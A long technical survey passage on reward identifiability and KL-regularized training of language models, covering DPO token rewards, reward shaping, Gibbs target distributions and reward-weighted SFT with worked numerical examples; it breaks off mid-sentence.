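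Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone had asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000 and received an offer at the bottom of that range. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. They then computed every token's log-ratio. The altered tokens stood out, and the others kept similar values. The second error stood out even though the summary already contained the first. Two more posts gave similar results.

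These are a few selected examples, which Rafailov and colleagues call qualitative, and they ask for a larger study. They do not count how often the log-ratios find an error, or check whether the reference model's own probabilities would have identified the same tokens. The theory also allows for failure, because training on complete answers fits only their totals, so many wrong ways of dividing credit among tokens could fit a finite dataset equally well. Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

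### Search by probability

Developers sometimes improve answers by searching over continuations with a separately trained value function. They search for the next few tokens that maximize the sum of the tokens' reward, β log π_ref, and the soft value of the text where the search stops. Substituting the advantage formula cancels the intermediate values and reduces this sum to β times the log-probability of the tokens under the optimal policy, plus a constant that depends only on the starting text. For an optimal policy, searching for high probability is therefore equivalent to searching for high value and doesn't require a separate value function.

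Search can still improve on choosing the most probable token at each step. If the rewards in the two-token example are instead ln 3 for AA and AB, ln 4 for BA and 0 for BB, the best answer is BA, with probability 4/11. But the two answers that begin with A have a combined weight of 6, compared with 5 for those that begin with B, so A is the more likely first token. Always choosing the most probable token therefore leads to AA or AB. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, finds BA with two beams.

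Rafailov and colleagues ran beam search on DPO models trained at three values of β. GPT-4 compared their summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries that people had preferred. Using five beams improved the win rate by 10 to 15 percent over a single beam. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became far longer. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization, where a wider search finds answers that score well under the learned reward but that GPT-4 rates poorly.

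That reading fits the theory, but the gain from five beams is weak evidence for it, because beam search also often helps translation models not trained on preferences. A sharper test would compare beam search with a search that uses an explicitly trained value function on the same model. Rafailov and colleagues compare their gain only with improvements others reported for such searches.

The example with BA also shows that the logits are soft Q-values at only one temperature. Developers often sample at a lower temperature by multiplying all logits by a constant. In this example, doubling the logits makes the probability of choosing A first 0.59, but the optimal policy for the same reward at β = 0.5 would choose A first with probability 0.51. The probabilities differ because lowering the temperature also changes the soft values, and the doubled logits still contain those from the original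 temperature.

### Models that score complete answers

A reward for complete answers defines an energy-based model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) defines such a model by assigning each possible output a single number, its energy, with probability proportional to exp(−energy). The reward is the negative energy. Most language models are autoregressive, so they choose each token based only on the text before it. An energy-based model can instead score the whole answer at once, but turning its scores into probabilities requires a sum over all possible answers.

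Blondel and colleagues prove that the soft Bellman equation is a one-to-one map between energy-based and autoregressive models in function space. Any given answer has the same probability under an energy-based model with token rewards r as under an autoregressive model with the matching logits q. The soft value at the prompt is the logarithm of the sum, over all answers, of the exponentiated total reward. The map between r and q is essentially the one in Rafailov and colleagues' lemma. Blondel and colleagues also explain what the map implies for training, how much computation it takes, and how errors affect it.

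It implies that the two kinds of model have the same minimum training loss on any data distribution. Fitting the energy-based model by maximum likelihood is inverse RL with an unconstrained reward, so the result also follows from the return decomposition. If the network can represent any function, teacher forcing, which trains each next-token prediction on the true preceding text, is therefore an optimal way to fit a distribution over whole answers.

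Converting logits into rewards takes far less computation than converting rewards into logits. To get the rewards for one answer, a program needs the soft value at each position, which takes VT operations for a vocabulary of V tokens and an answer of T tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an answer of ten, that is 320,000 operations. To convert rewards into logits, the program has to consider every possible continuation, so the number of operations grows as V^T, or about 10^45 for the same sizes. SFT avoids this calculation because the demonstrations already come from the distribution that the logits should match. When developers have a reward but no demonstrations, they have to use RL to approximate the calculation by trial and error.

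The paper's experiment is small enough to calculate everything exactly. One setting has eight tokens and answers of length four, giving 4,096 possible answers, and another has four tokens and answers of length eight, giving 65,536. Blondel and colleagues trained pairs of transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with either 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. The autoregressive model in each pair could see only earlier tokens, while the energy-based model could see the full answer. Both reached the same minimum loss, as the theorem predicts. Their losses also stayed close throughout training, which the theorem does not guarantee because the networks have different structures and could have learned at different speeds.

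The researchers also converted the trained energy-based model's scores into logits and compared them with the autoregressive model's. The logits converged for one type of target distribution. For another, which put almost all its probability on a single answer, only the probabilities converged. When one answer has probability close to 1, large changes in the logits barely affect it, so two models that behave alike can imply very different rewards.

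Training used the exact average over all possible answers, with nothing held out, so the experiment tested the theorem under nearly ideal conditions. A language model is trained on a tiny fraction of possible texts and has to generalize to the rest. The experiment did not test whether the two kinds of model generalize equally well.

### The effect of errors in the logits

Real networks only approximate the exact logits. Blondel and colleagues prove that if no logit is off by more than ε in any context that can follow the prompt, the KL divergence between the exact and approximate distributions over answers is at most 2Tε in either direction. For T = 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20 nats. A difference of 20 nats in log-probability is a factor of about 485 million in probability, so the bound gives almost no assurance about answers of this length.

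The actual divergence must be far smaller. For a single token, the divergence equals log E[exp(h)] − E[h], where h is the error in each token's logit and E averages over the tokens. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, bounds this by ε²/2. Over 1,000 tokens, the bound is Tε²/2 = 0.05 nats, or a factor of about 1.05. This bound is tighter than the earlier one for any error below 4. It still grows with the length of the answer, and an error of 0.1 would allow 5 nats over the same 1,000 tokens.

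Either way, the harder problem is knowing ε, because it is the largest error over all possible contexts and nobody can check them all. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that, for any desired ε, some causal transformer achieves it, but the transformer's internal representation has to grow with the vocabulary. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find this transformer.

### What "the model looks ahead" means

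Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token models can look ahead, because the correct logit for a token includes the soft value of everything that might follow. This is correct as a claim about the target of training. In the two-token example, a first A should have probability 0.8 because of the answers it leads to. If demonstrators choose their opening words with the ending in mind, the probabilities of the model that best fits their text will reflect that planning, so the next-token loss does not rule out looking ahead.

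The soft Q-value interpretation is a much weaker statement about what happens inside a network. The 0.8 is also the share of demonstrations that begin with A, so a program that only counts first tokens would produce it without representing any continuation. Every distribution over text obeys the chain rule, whether or not planning produced it. Researchers have to examine a network's internal computation, or test it on problems where counting would fail, to find out whether it evaluates possible endings before it writes an opening.

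Such problems can be very hard for a model that sees only earlier tokens. Suppose a prompt gives the product of two large primes and asks for the smaller one. Scoring a complete answer takes little more than a division. But the correct logits for the first digit depend on the factor itself, and no known method for ordinary computers factors large numbers quickly. By the theorem, the exact logits exist, but no practical network could compute them. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the logits have to contain both the immediate reward and a summary of all possible futures. They leave open how much harder the logits are to learn than the reward, and how much it helps if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

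They think the difficulty of reaching the minimum of the loss, not the loss itself, also explains the planning failures that other researchers have found in models trained by teacher forcing. Their theorem is compatible with that explanation but cannot establish it, because the theorem describes only the minimum.

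## Different rewards that produce the same language model

The SFT model of the two-token example is optimal for at least two different rewards. One gives a reward only at the last token, so the answer AA receives 0 for its first A and ln 6 ≈ 1.792 for its second. The other gives each token the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.223 for the first A and −0.288 for the second. A reward computed from a model's logits is therefore only one of many for which the model is optimal. The conclusions that can be drawn from it depend on how the others differ from it.

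### Three changes that leave the optimal model the same

A *prompt offset* adds a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to the prompt x. This raises every policy's expected reward on that prompt by c(x) and doesn't change the policy's entropy. The objective therefore rises by the same amount for all policies, and the optimal policy stays the same.

*Potential-based shaping* moves reward between tokens. Choose any function Φ of the text, called the potential, that is zero for finished answers. Then change each token's reward to

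r_new(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the text s with token a appended. Over a whole answer, the potentials of the intermediate texts cancel in pairs, as the soft values do in the return decomposition. Only −Φ(x) remains, the same for every answer to the prompt x, so the proof for prompt offsets applies. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies in every decision process, including those with random transitions. Their theorem concerned agents without an entropy bonus, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

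*Joint scaling* multiplies the reward and the temperature by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's objective value by that number, so the best policy again stays the same. Doubling the rewards but not the temperature does change the model, and in the two-token example it would raise the probability of AA from 0.6 to 0.857.

The same proofs work with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, because neither depends on the reward. They also hold for every policy, not only the best one. The objective is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive factor at every parameter value, so the equivalences hold even if the network cannot represent every function. Training may still go differently in practice, because many RL algorithms estimate values from limited samples, and shaping can make those values easier or harder to estimate.

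Adding a constant c(s) to all the logits in each state doesn't change any probabilities, but it changes the recovered reward by c(s) − c(s′). This is also shaping, with Φ = −c, as Rafailov and colleagues observe. In a real model, these constants depend on initialization and other details of training.

### From one reward to the other

In the two-token example, the potential that connects the two rewards is the soft value of the reward given at the end. It is ln 10 at the prompt, ln 8 after an A, ln 2 after a B, and zero for finished answers.

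| Token | Reward only at the end | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0 | ln 8 − ln 10 | −0.223 |
| First B | 0 | ln 2 − ln 10 | −1.609 |
| A after A | ln 6 | −ln 8 | −0.288 |
| B after A | ln 2 | −ln 8 | −1.386 |
| A or B after B | 0 | −ln 2 | −0.693 |

The total for AA falls from 1.792 to −0.511, and the total for BB from 0 to −2.303. The totals for all four answers fall by the same amount, ln 10 ≈ 2.303. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that shaping any reward with its own soft value, as done here, gives β log π, where π is the optimal policy for that reward.

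Other potentials produce stranger rewards. For example, Φ could be −100 after a first A and zero everywhere else. Applying it to the reward that arrives at the end subtracts 100 from the reward for a first A and adds 100 to the reward for whichever token follows. These changes cancel, so the optimal model still starts with A 80 percent of the time.

### What the probabilities determine

At a fixed temperature, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. (A prompt offset is a special case, with a potential of −c(x) at the prompt and zero elsewhere.) Suppose two rewards, r₁ and r₂, have the same optimal policy π. For each of them, β log π equals the token's reward plus the soft value of the next state minus that of the present one, so

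r₁(s, a) + V₁(s′) − V₁(s) = r₂(s, a) + V₂(s′) − V₂(s)

Rearranging this shows that r₂ is r₁ shaped with the potential V₁ − V₂.

Cao and colleagues prove a version of this for processes that run forever with a discount factor below 1, and find the same ambiguity in tasks of finite length. If a policy gives every action a positive probability, each possible value function goes with exactly one reward, and the policy doesn't determine which value function is right. They explain this intuitively by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per state. The two-token example has six token rewards, three independent probabilities and three free potentials.

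With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, only one number in 32,000 is free, but these free numbers determine how much of a token's value is immediate reward and how much comes from what follows it.

The result is this precise because of the entropy bonus. Without it, always writing AA is optimal for any reward that ranks AA first, so we can tell from the policy which answer is best but not by how much. The precision also depends on the policy being the true optimum. If a model has to write A with the same probability at both positions, moving one unit of reward from AB to BA has no effect on the model, even though this change is not shaping.

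Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theorem to continuous states and actions. Their version also allows the reward to take any value in situations that never occur. For a language model, this means that demonstrations on one set of prompts do not constrain the reward for other prompts.

They also work out when a restricted reward class removes the ambiguity. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the data leave a combination of weights undetermined exactly when that combination amounts to shaping. A reward proportional to the number of A's has a unique weight, ln 3 for the ten demonstrations. If the number of B's is added as a second feature, only the difference between the two weights matters, because every answer has two tokens and raising both weights by 1 adds 2 to every answer's total reward. With answers of varying length, the data would determine both weights, because a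 bonus for every token would favor longer answers. We can trust a unique weight only as much as we trust the assumption that the demonstrator's reward has this form.

### What other data could add

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit demonstrations or comparisons of trajectories equally well, even with infinite data. More demonstrations of the same kind would therefore not show which of these rewards is correct, but a different kind might.

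Cao and colleagues consider two agents that share a reward but have different discount factors or environments. If the effect of this difference is varied enough, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Shaping depends on the next state and the discount factor, so a potential that cancels out for one agent generally does not for the other.

Suppose a second demonstrator in the two-token example has a discount factor of 0.5. With the reward that arrives at the end, this demonstrator starts with A 67 percent of the time. With the log-probability reward, it still starts with A 80 percent of the time, because the future value is zero after either token. The second demonstrator's behavior would therefore show which reward is correct.

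Demonstrations from a second writer with a different discount factor would still not determine the reward up to a single constant. Adding one constant to both first-token rewards and a different constant to all the second-token rewards would not change either writer's behavior. Longer answers leave more freedom. With three tokens instead of two, a second discount factor reduces the number of free potentials only from seven to four. Developers would also need to know each writer's discount factor, which ordinary demonstrations do not reveal.

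A second environment is harder to find, because appending a token always has the same result. New prompts do not count as a new environment, and each one has its own offset. An experimenter could create one artificially, for example by replacing every first token with B and telling the demonstrator in advance. The demonstrator would then pick A half the time under the reward that arrives at the end, because the first choice would no longer matter, but still 80 percent of the time under the log-probability reward.

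Observing the optimal policies in two environments can still fail to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that this happens if shaping the reward in each environment can produce the same new reward in both. Adding a constant to both first-token rewards meets this condition in the experiment with the replaced token.

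Agents that use tools offer a more natural source of variation. An improved search tool changes which pages follow a query, so comparing the agent's behavior before and after the improvement would reveal something about the reward. But the agent still writes its queries and answers by appending tokens, and the comparison would not detect shaping within those stretches of text. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward if the equations from the two environments are nearly redundant.

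Observing a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different temperature does not help identify the rewards of individual tokens, because shaping preserves the optimal policy at every temperature. We can infer only the ratio of the two temperatures. For instance, if the log-odds of AA over AB are ln 3 for the first demonstrator and 2 ln 3 for the second, the second has half the temperature of the first.

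Kim and colleagues (2021) found a way to identify the reward from a single demonstrator, which Cao and colleagues report and generalize. The demonstrator has a limited number of steps, and the reward for an action in a given state does not change over time. With one step left, the demonstrator's choice reflects only the immediate reward, provided nothing of value follows the end. With more steps left, a choice in the same state also reflects future rewards, so comparing the choices separates immediate from future rewards. In a deterministic process, this determines the reward up to a constant if, for example, the starting state loops back to itself, every other state is reachable from it, and there are enough steps.

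Text generation never meets this requirement. Each partial text can occur at only one step, so an observer never sees a choice from the same state with a different number of steps left. Assuming that the reward does not depend on time therefore rules nothing out. Cao and colleagues prove that a starting state that never recurs is enough to prevent identifying the reward, because adding any constant to that state's rewards does not change behavior.

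Human comparisons could supply some of the missing information about the reward. When people compare two answers to the same prompt, the prompt offset cancels out. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would determine how the offsets differ, provided people's choices depended on total reward in the same way. These comparisons would require people to judge, for example, whether a good poem is better than a correct sum.

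### A claim that next-token training gives a unique reward

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a reward computed partly from the model's own probabilities to train models to reason. They argue in an appendix that next-token training makes the reward recovered from the logits unique. They accept that two rewards with the same optimal policy differ by a potential, but they think the softmax layer fixes this potential because it has to normalize the probabilities in every state. They conclude that the recovered reward is the unique one of minimal norm, meaning the smallest by some measure of size.

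The exact logits determine a unique reward, but different rewards can produce the same policy, and next-token training can learn only the policy from the data. Normalization cannot determine the potential because it removes the constant c(s).

A developer could remove the ambiguity by convention, for example by using log-probabilities as the logits. The recovered reward is then log π, but this is not the reward with the smallest norm. In the two-token example, the squares of the six token rewards add up to 5.61 for the log-probability reward and 3.69 for the reward that arrives at the end. The smallest possible sum is 1.12. The reward that achieves it gives 0.414 to a first A and −0.414 to a first B. After an A, it gives 0.756 to A and −0.342 to B, and after a B, it gives −0.207 to either token. Weighting each square by how often the token occurs would select a different reward.

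Choosing a representative is reasonable. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates a least-squares representative while acknowledging that the true reward is only partially identifiable. Chen and colleagues, however, conclude that the recovered rewards converge to the one that generated the training text. This cannot hold in general, because demonstrators with either of the two rewards in the two-token example would write the same text, and their reward could not be determined from it.

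Their training method does not depend on this claim. The final reward includes their own shaping term, which cancels the soft values and leaves only the token's log-probability and a term measuring how far the model's predictions diverge from a consensus of its verified answers. Neither depends on the constants in the logits.

### Which comparisons are meaningful

A comparison is meaningful if it gives the same result for every reward that could explain the model. The three rewards worked out for the two-token example agree on some quantities and not on others:

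| Quantity | Reward only at the end | Log-probability reward | Minimal-norm reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for AA minus total for AB | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Soft Q-value of first A minus that of first B | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Total for AA | 1.792 | −0.511 | 1.171 |
| Reward for first A | 0 | −0.223 | 0.414 |
| Reward for first A minus reward for first B | 0 | 1.386 | 0.828 |

The difference in total reward between two complete answers to one prompt is always β times the logarithm of their probability ratio. The same holds for the soft Q-values of two possible next tokens after the same text. These differences scale with β, so a statement such as "AA is better by 1.099" holds only for a particular temperature β, but the ratio of two differences does not depend on β. Some training methods divide each total by the answer's length. When two answers to the same prompt have different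 lengths, the difference between their divided rewards depends on the prompt offset.

The absolute size and sign of a reward are not meaningful. This is also true for a single token, whose reward can be negative under one valid reward function and positive under another. A token's log-probability, or its log-ratio to a reference model, does have a stable meaning as an advantage. But an advantage includes everything the token makes possible later, so a high value is not evidence that the token itself was rewarded.

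Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. A developer who trains a text-only model on any of these rewards at the original temperature gets the same optimal model. The rewards also remain equivalent if the developer adds the same second reward to each, because the sums still differ only by shaping. Limiting every token's reward to a fixed range, however, can change the optimal model. If shaping subtracts 100 from the reward for the first A and adds 100 to the reward for the next token, limiting each reward to between -10 and 10 would erase small differences in the first token's reward and the difference between AA and AB.

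Comparing scores across prompts is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a sum a probability of 0.95, and gives each of a thousand equally good names for a cat a probability of 0.001. The correct sum has a log-probability of −0.05, while each name has −6.9 only because there are so many good names. A developer who kept the highest-scoring answers from a mixed dataset would throw away all the cat names. Ranking the answers to each prompt separately would avoid this problem.

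## KL-regularized RL as fitting a fixed target distribution

Many rewards can produce the same language model, but a reward, a reference model and a temperature together determine a single optimal model. Its probabilities have a simple formula, which shows that KL-regularized RL, like SFT, fits the model to a fixed distribution over answers.

### The target and the identity

For a single prompt, define a target distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward:

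π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β )

Theorists call a distribution of this form a Gibbs distribution, with Z as its normalizer. The KL divergence from any model π to the target is

KL(π, π\*) = KL(π, π_ref) − E_π[ r(y) ]/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The left side is the RL objective. On the right, β log Z does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when the model equals the target, so the target is the unique optimum. Because the two sides agree at every parameter value, the equivalence also holds for a network that cannot represent the target.

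In the two-token example with β = 1 and the reward given at the end, Z = (6 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Weight exp(r)/Z | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | ln 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| AB | 0.25 | ln 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The target is the SFT solution, and it has the maximum score, ln 2.5 ≈ 0.916. The reference model has an average reward of 0.621 and no penalty, so its score is 0.621. The identity gives the same value, ln 2.5 − 0.295 = 0.621. A model that always writes AA has a reward of 1.792 and a penalty of 1.386, so its score is about 0.405.

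### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, and the evidence is a hypothetical observation that the answer is good. The likelihood of that observation given each answer is exp(r/β). The target is the posterior, which RL approximates.

A probability cannot exceed one, so the derivation requires rewards of zero or less. Any reward with a maximum can be made to meet this condition by subtracting the maximum, which is only a prompt offset. In the two-token example, subtracting ln 6 from each reward makes the probability of the evidence 1 for AA, 1/3 for AB, and 1/6 for BA and BB. Bayes' rule then gives AA a posterior probability of 0.6.

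Suppose the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the target is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the target instead weights the reference model's probability of each text by the square of the probability that the text is inoffensive, as if two independent judges had both found it inoffensive.

On this view, choosing a target distribution is separate from choosing how to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues note that a developer could also leave the model unchanged and filter its samples. In the example, keeping every AA, a third of the ABs and a sixth of the rest gives exactly the target distribution and discards seven samples in twelve.

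Korbak and colleagues also suggest that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward alone ruins the model, while a method that fits a target without RL works about as well as KL-regularized RL. The identity isn't evidence for either description, since both give every model the same score up to a constant. The Bayesian description explains why the penalty has its form. It doesn't determine which reward or temperature a developer should use, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on such settings.

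The paper also mentions a finding by Bai and colleagues that it cannot explain: during training, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The formula partly accounts for this, because if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model with standard deviation σ, the target at any temperature improves the average reward by σ√(2 KL). But Bai and colleagues measured models partway through training, which need not match the target for any temperature.

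### Removing the penalty

In the example, the target probability of AA rises from 0.418 at β = 2 to 0.6 at β = 1, 0.857 at β = 0.5 and 0.99998 at β = 0.1. At β = 0 the formula no longer applies, and the optimal model always writes AA. If β = 0 and several answers tie for the highest reward, any way of dividing the probability among them is optimal, so a model asked to name a cat could give the same name every time.

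Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse". A perfect reward and perfect exploration would not prevent it, because the objective penalizes putting probability on any answer but the best. They cite reports of reduced fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation. They argue that collapse matters even for a sum with one correct answer, because a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and the single most probable output is often poor.

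### Reward-weighted SFT

RL minimizes the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own answers. The forward KL to the same target averages over the target's answers. Since the target is a reweighted reference model, that average can use samples from the reference model:

KL(π\*, π) = constant − (1/Z) E_ref[ exp( r(y)/β ) log π(y) ]

Minimizing this is SFT on the reference model's own answers, with each answer weighted by exp(r/β). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) calls it reward-weighted SFT.

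Suppose the reference model in the two-token example writes forty answers, ten of each kind. After weighting, they count as 24 AAs, 8 ABs, 4 BAs and 4 BBs. The ten demonstrations have the same proportions, so the weighted average loss equals the ordinary SFT loss for every model. RL shares only its optimum with weighted and ordinary SFT. If the network cannot reach the target, minimizing the KL divergence in one direction will generally produce a different model from minimizing it in the other.

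Fan's equivalence requires a positive β, rewards that are bounded above, and a reference model that gives positive probability to every answer the trained model can write. Fan extends the argument to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. This extension needs the stronger assumptions that the order of the examples carries no information and that pretraining has brought the model close to the best possible Bayesian predictor. Fan acknowledges that the order of examples affects real models.

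### Different routes to the same optimum

Methods with the same optimum can move an answer's probability in opposite directions on the first step. For example, suppose each of the four answers has its own logit and training starts from the reference model. The first RL step raises the probability of AB because its reward, 0.693, is slightly above the average of 0.621. The first step of reward-weighted SFT lowers it because AB's weight, 0.8, is below the average of 1. Both methods eventually bring the probability to 0.2.

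Fan compared the directions of real updates to the language model Qwen3-4B using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the samples came from a policy close to the reference model, the updates from PPO and GRPO, two common RL algorithms, had a similarity of 1.000 in all three runs. The updates from GRPO and reward-weighted SFT had similarities between 0.11 and 0.20.

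Fan attributes the low similarity to SFT learning from individual tokens and RL from whole answers. This explanation is doubtful, because under both methods a weight on a whole answer multiplies the gradient of every token in it equally. Moreover, if rewards are either 0 or 1, the expected gradients for one prompt should be parallel as long as the model equals the reference. Sampling noise may be a larger part of the explanation. All the weights in reward-weighted SFT are positive, so each update also pushes the model to imitate its samples regardless of their reward. This push cancels only on average, and GRPO reduces it by subtracting the average reward first.

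In a separate comparison on 256 math problems, a reward-weighted method solved 106, SFT 100 and GRPO 97. The interval for the gap between the reward-weighted model and the best standard method ran from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points. This single run is too uncertain to show either that the methods are equally good or that one is better.

### Good answers that the reference model rarely writes

The population formula does not show how many samples the method needs. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in 10,000, every other answer has a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. The target gives the correct answer a probability of 0.69. But a batch of 1,000 reference samples has a 90 percent chance of containing no correct answer. All weights are then equal, and the model learns only to imitate the reference. If the batch contains one correct answer, that answer has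 96 percent of the total weight.

Fan measures this problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 24 for the 40 answers in the two-token example and 1.1 for the batch of 1,000 with one correct answer. RL on the same samples does no better, because a batch in which every answer has the same reward provides no reward differences to learn from.

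From this, Fan concludes that training needs a short supervised stage first, to make good answers common enough to sample. In the accompanying experiment, with the model's thinking mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, 99.2 percent of prompts gave no variation in reward. Turning thinking off and doubling the limit reduced this to 60 percent. The change shows that RL needs some variation in reward. But the experiment did not test whether supervised training was necessary, because both conditions started from the same supervised model and only 0.6 percent of the original answers could be parsed.

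An answer with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability in the target, whatever its reward. If the reference model in the two-token example gave BA zero probability, the target would be 0.667 for AA, 0.222 for AB and 0.111 for BB, while SFT on the ten demonstrations would still give BA a probability of 0.1. Very small reference probabilities are also hard to overcome. An answer would need a reward of 27.6β to rise from a probability of one in a trillion to one in two if all other answers had a reward of 0.

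For agents, the result also requires that the model can match the target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) assumes this in its proof for entire trajectories, but it may be impossible when tool results are random. In the earlier search example, half of all searches find a useful page. Under the target, 88 percent of trajectories contain a useful page, but no choice of tokens can make the search tool more reliable.

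### When the reference model moves

In large RL runs, the copy of the model that generates answers often lags behind the copy in training. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the older copy, called the sampler, as the reference model. Taking logarithms of the target formula gives an equation for every answer:

β log( π(y)/π_sampler(y) ) = r(y) − β log Z

Zhang fits this equation by least squares on the sampler's answers. Since Z depends on the rewards of all possible answers, Zhang replaces β log Z with the sampler's average reward plus β KL(π_sampler, π). In the two-token example, this estimate is 0.621 at the start and 0.621 + 0.295 = 0.916, the correct value, when the model reaches the target.

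The regression, RL and reward-weighted SFT have the same optimum in function space, but Zhang notes that they can differ when the network is limited. With the exact Z, the regression gradient differs from the RL gradient only in lacking the factor π/π_sampler. The two gradients therefore agree when the model equals the sampler and can diverge once the model moves away from the sampler.

Zhang recommends a token-level version that uses each token's expected reward under the sampler, which changes the target. In the two-token example, answers that begin with A have an average reward of 1.242 and those that begin with B have 0, so the target starts with A 77.6 percent of the time and gives AA a probability of 0.582 instead of 0.6. The target changes because ordinary values average rewards. Soft values average the exponentials of rewards instead, and using them would restore the original target.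 The same qualification applies to Fan's token-level equivalence when its values are ordinary expected rewards. Zhang derives these methods but doesn't test them at scale.

A moving reference also weakens the protection against collapse, because a penalty toward the latest sampler limits how much the model changes in each round but not its total change. Suppose each round of training reaches its whole-answer target exactly and the result becomes the next sampler. After n rounds at temperature β, the model equals the fixed target for the original reference at temperature β/n. With β = 10, the probability of AA is 0.6 after ten rounds and 0.857 after twenty, and it approaches 1 with further rounds.

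This calculation suggests why stopping early can replace an explicit penalty toward the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that such penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. A run without a penalty can still end near one of the Gibbs targets if its steps are small and it stops early enough. Its effective temperature depends on the number and size of the steps. Ordinary gradient steps follow the path through these targets only approximately, so the final model may not match any of them exactly.

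### Preparing the reference model during SFT

Rewards also add up across training stages. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this to design an SFT stage for the RL that follows. The SFT model usually becomes the reference model for RL, so any answer that SFT has made nearly impossible is hard to recover. GIFT therefore uses a softer SFT target. At each position, it multiplies the base model's odds for the demonstrated token by e^b and preserves the ratios among the other tokens. As b grows, the demonstrated token's target probability approaches 1, its value in ordinary SFT on a single demonstration.

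The two stages add up exactly if they use the same reward. GIFT uses different rewards, the first for matching the demonstrated token and the second for a correct final answer. Zhao and colleagues describe the correspondence as structural. Ordinary SFT need not collapse. In the two-token example, the trained model starts with A only 80 percent of the time because two demonstrations start with B. Collapse is a greater risk in long texts, where most contexts occur just once in the data.

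Zhao and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 math problems with SFT and another 10,000 with RL, then averaged their scores on six math and coding benchmarks. They also tested the models on four benchmarks outside the training domain.

| Average score after RL | Ordinary SFT first | GIFT first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math and code | 55.06 | 59.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math and code | 34.12 | 39.07 |
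| Qwen2.5-7B, other domains | 59.78 | 64.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other domains | 46.97 | 55.24 |

Before RL, GIFT was slightly worse than SFT on the math benchmarks with one attempt per problem. With eight attempts, Qwen solved 63.2 percent after GIFT and 58.0 percent after SFT, which fits the idea that GIFT preserves useful alternatives. For Llama the difference was only 0.6 points. Mixing some of the base model's probabilities into the SFT target is a simpler way to soften it, but this barely improved the results after RL.

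The settings raise doubts about this explanation for Qwen. Zhao and colleagues used b = 20, which multiplies the odds of the demonstrated token by about 485 million. Even a token with a base-model probability of one in a million gets a target probability of 0.998, so the target is nearly the same as in ordinary SFT except at tokens with almost no probability under the base model. Leaving those few tokens alone may help, but it preserves far less of the base model's variety than one would expect from the theory. For Llama they used b = 10, which gives the same one-in-a-million token a target probability of only 0.02.

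## Forward KL, reverse KL and other divergences

SFT minimizes the forward KL to its target distribution, while KL-regularized RL minimizes the reverse KL. For a given target, both have the same optimum if the model can represent that target.

A common rule of thumb is that SFT covers modes while RL seeks them. A mode is an answer, or a group of similar answers, with high probability. The rule comes from the case where a model is too limited to match its target distribution.

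### A model that must choose its tokens independently

Suppose the target gives AA and BB probability 0.49 each and AB and BA probability 0.01 each, and the model has to draw its two tokens independently. It can set the probability of A at each position, but it cannot reproduce the target's correlation between the two tokens.

The forward KL depends on the model only through the average log-probability it assigns to the target's answers. Half of the target's tokens are A at each position, so the best model that chooses each token independently gives A and B equal probability. Half of that model's answers are AB or BA, which the target almost never produces.

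For the reverse KL, let a and b be the probabilities of A at the first and second positions. At a minimum they satisfy

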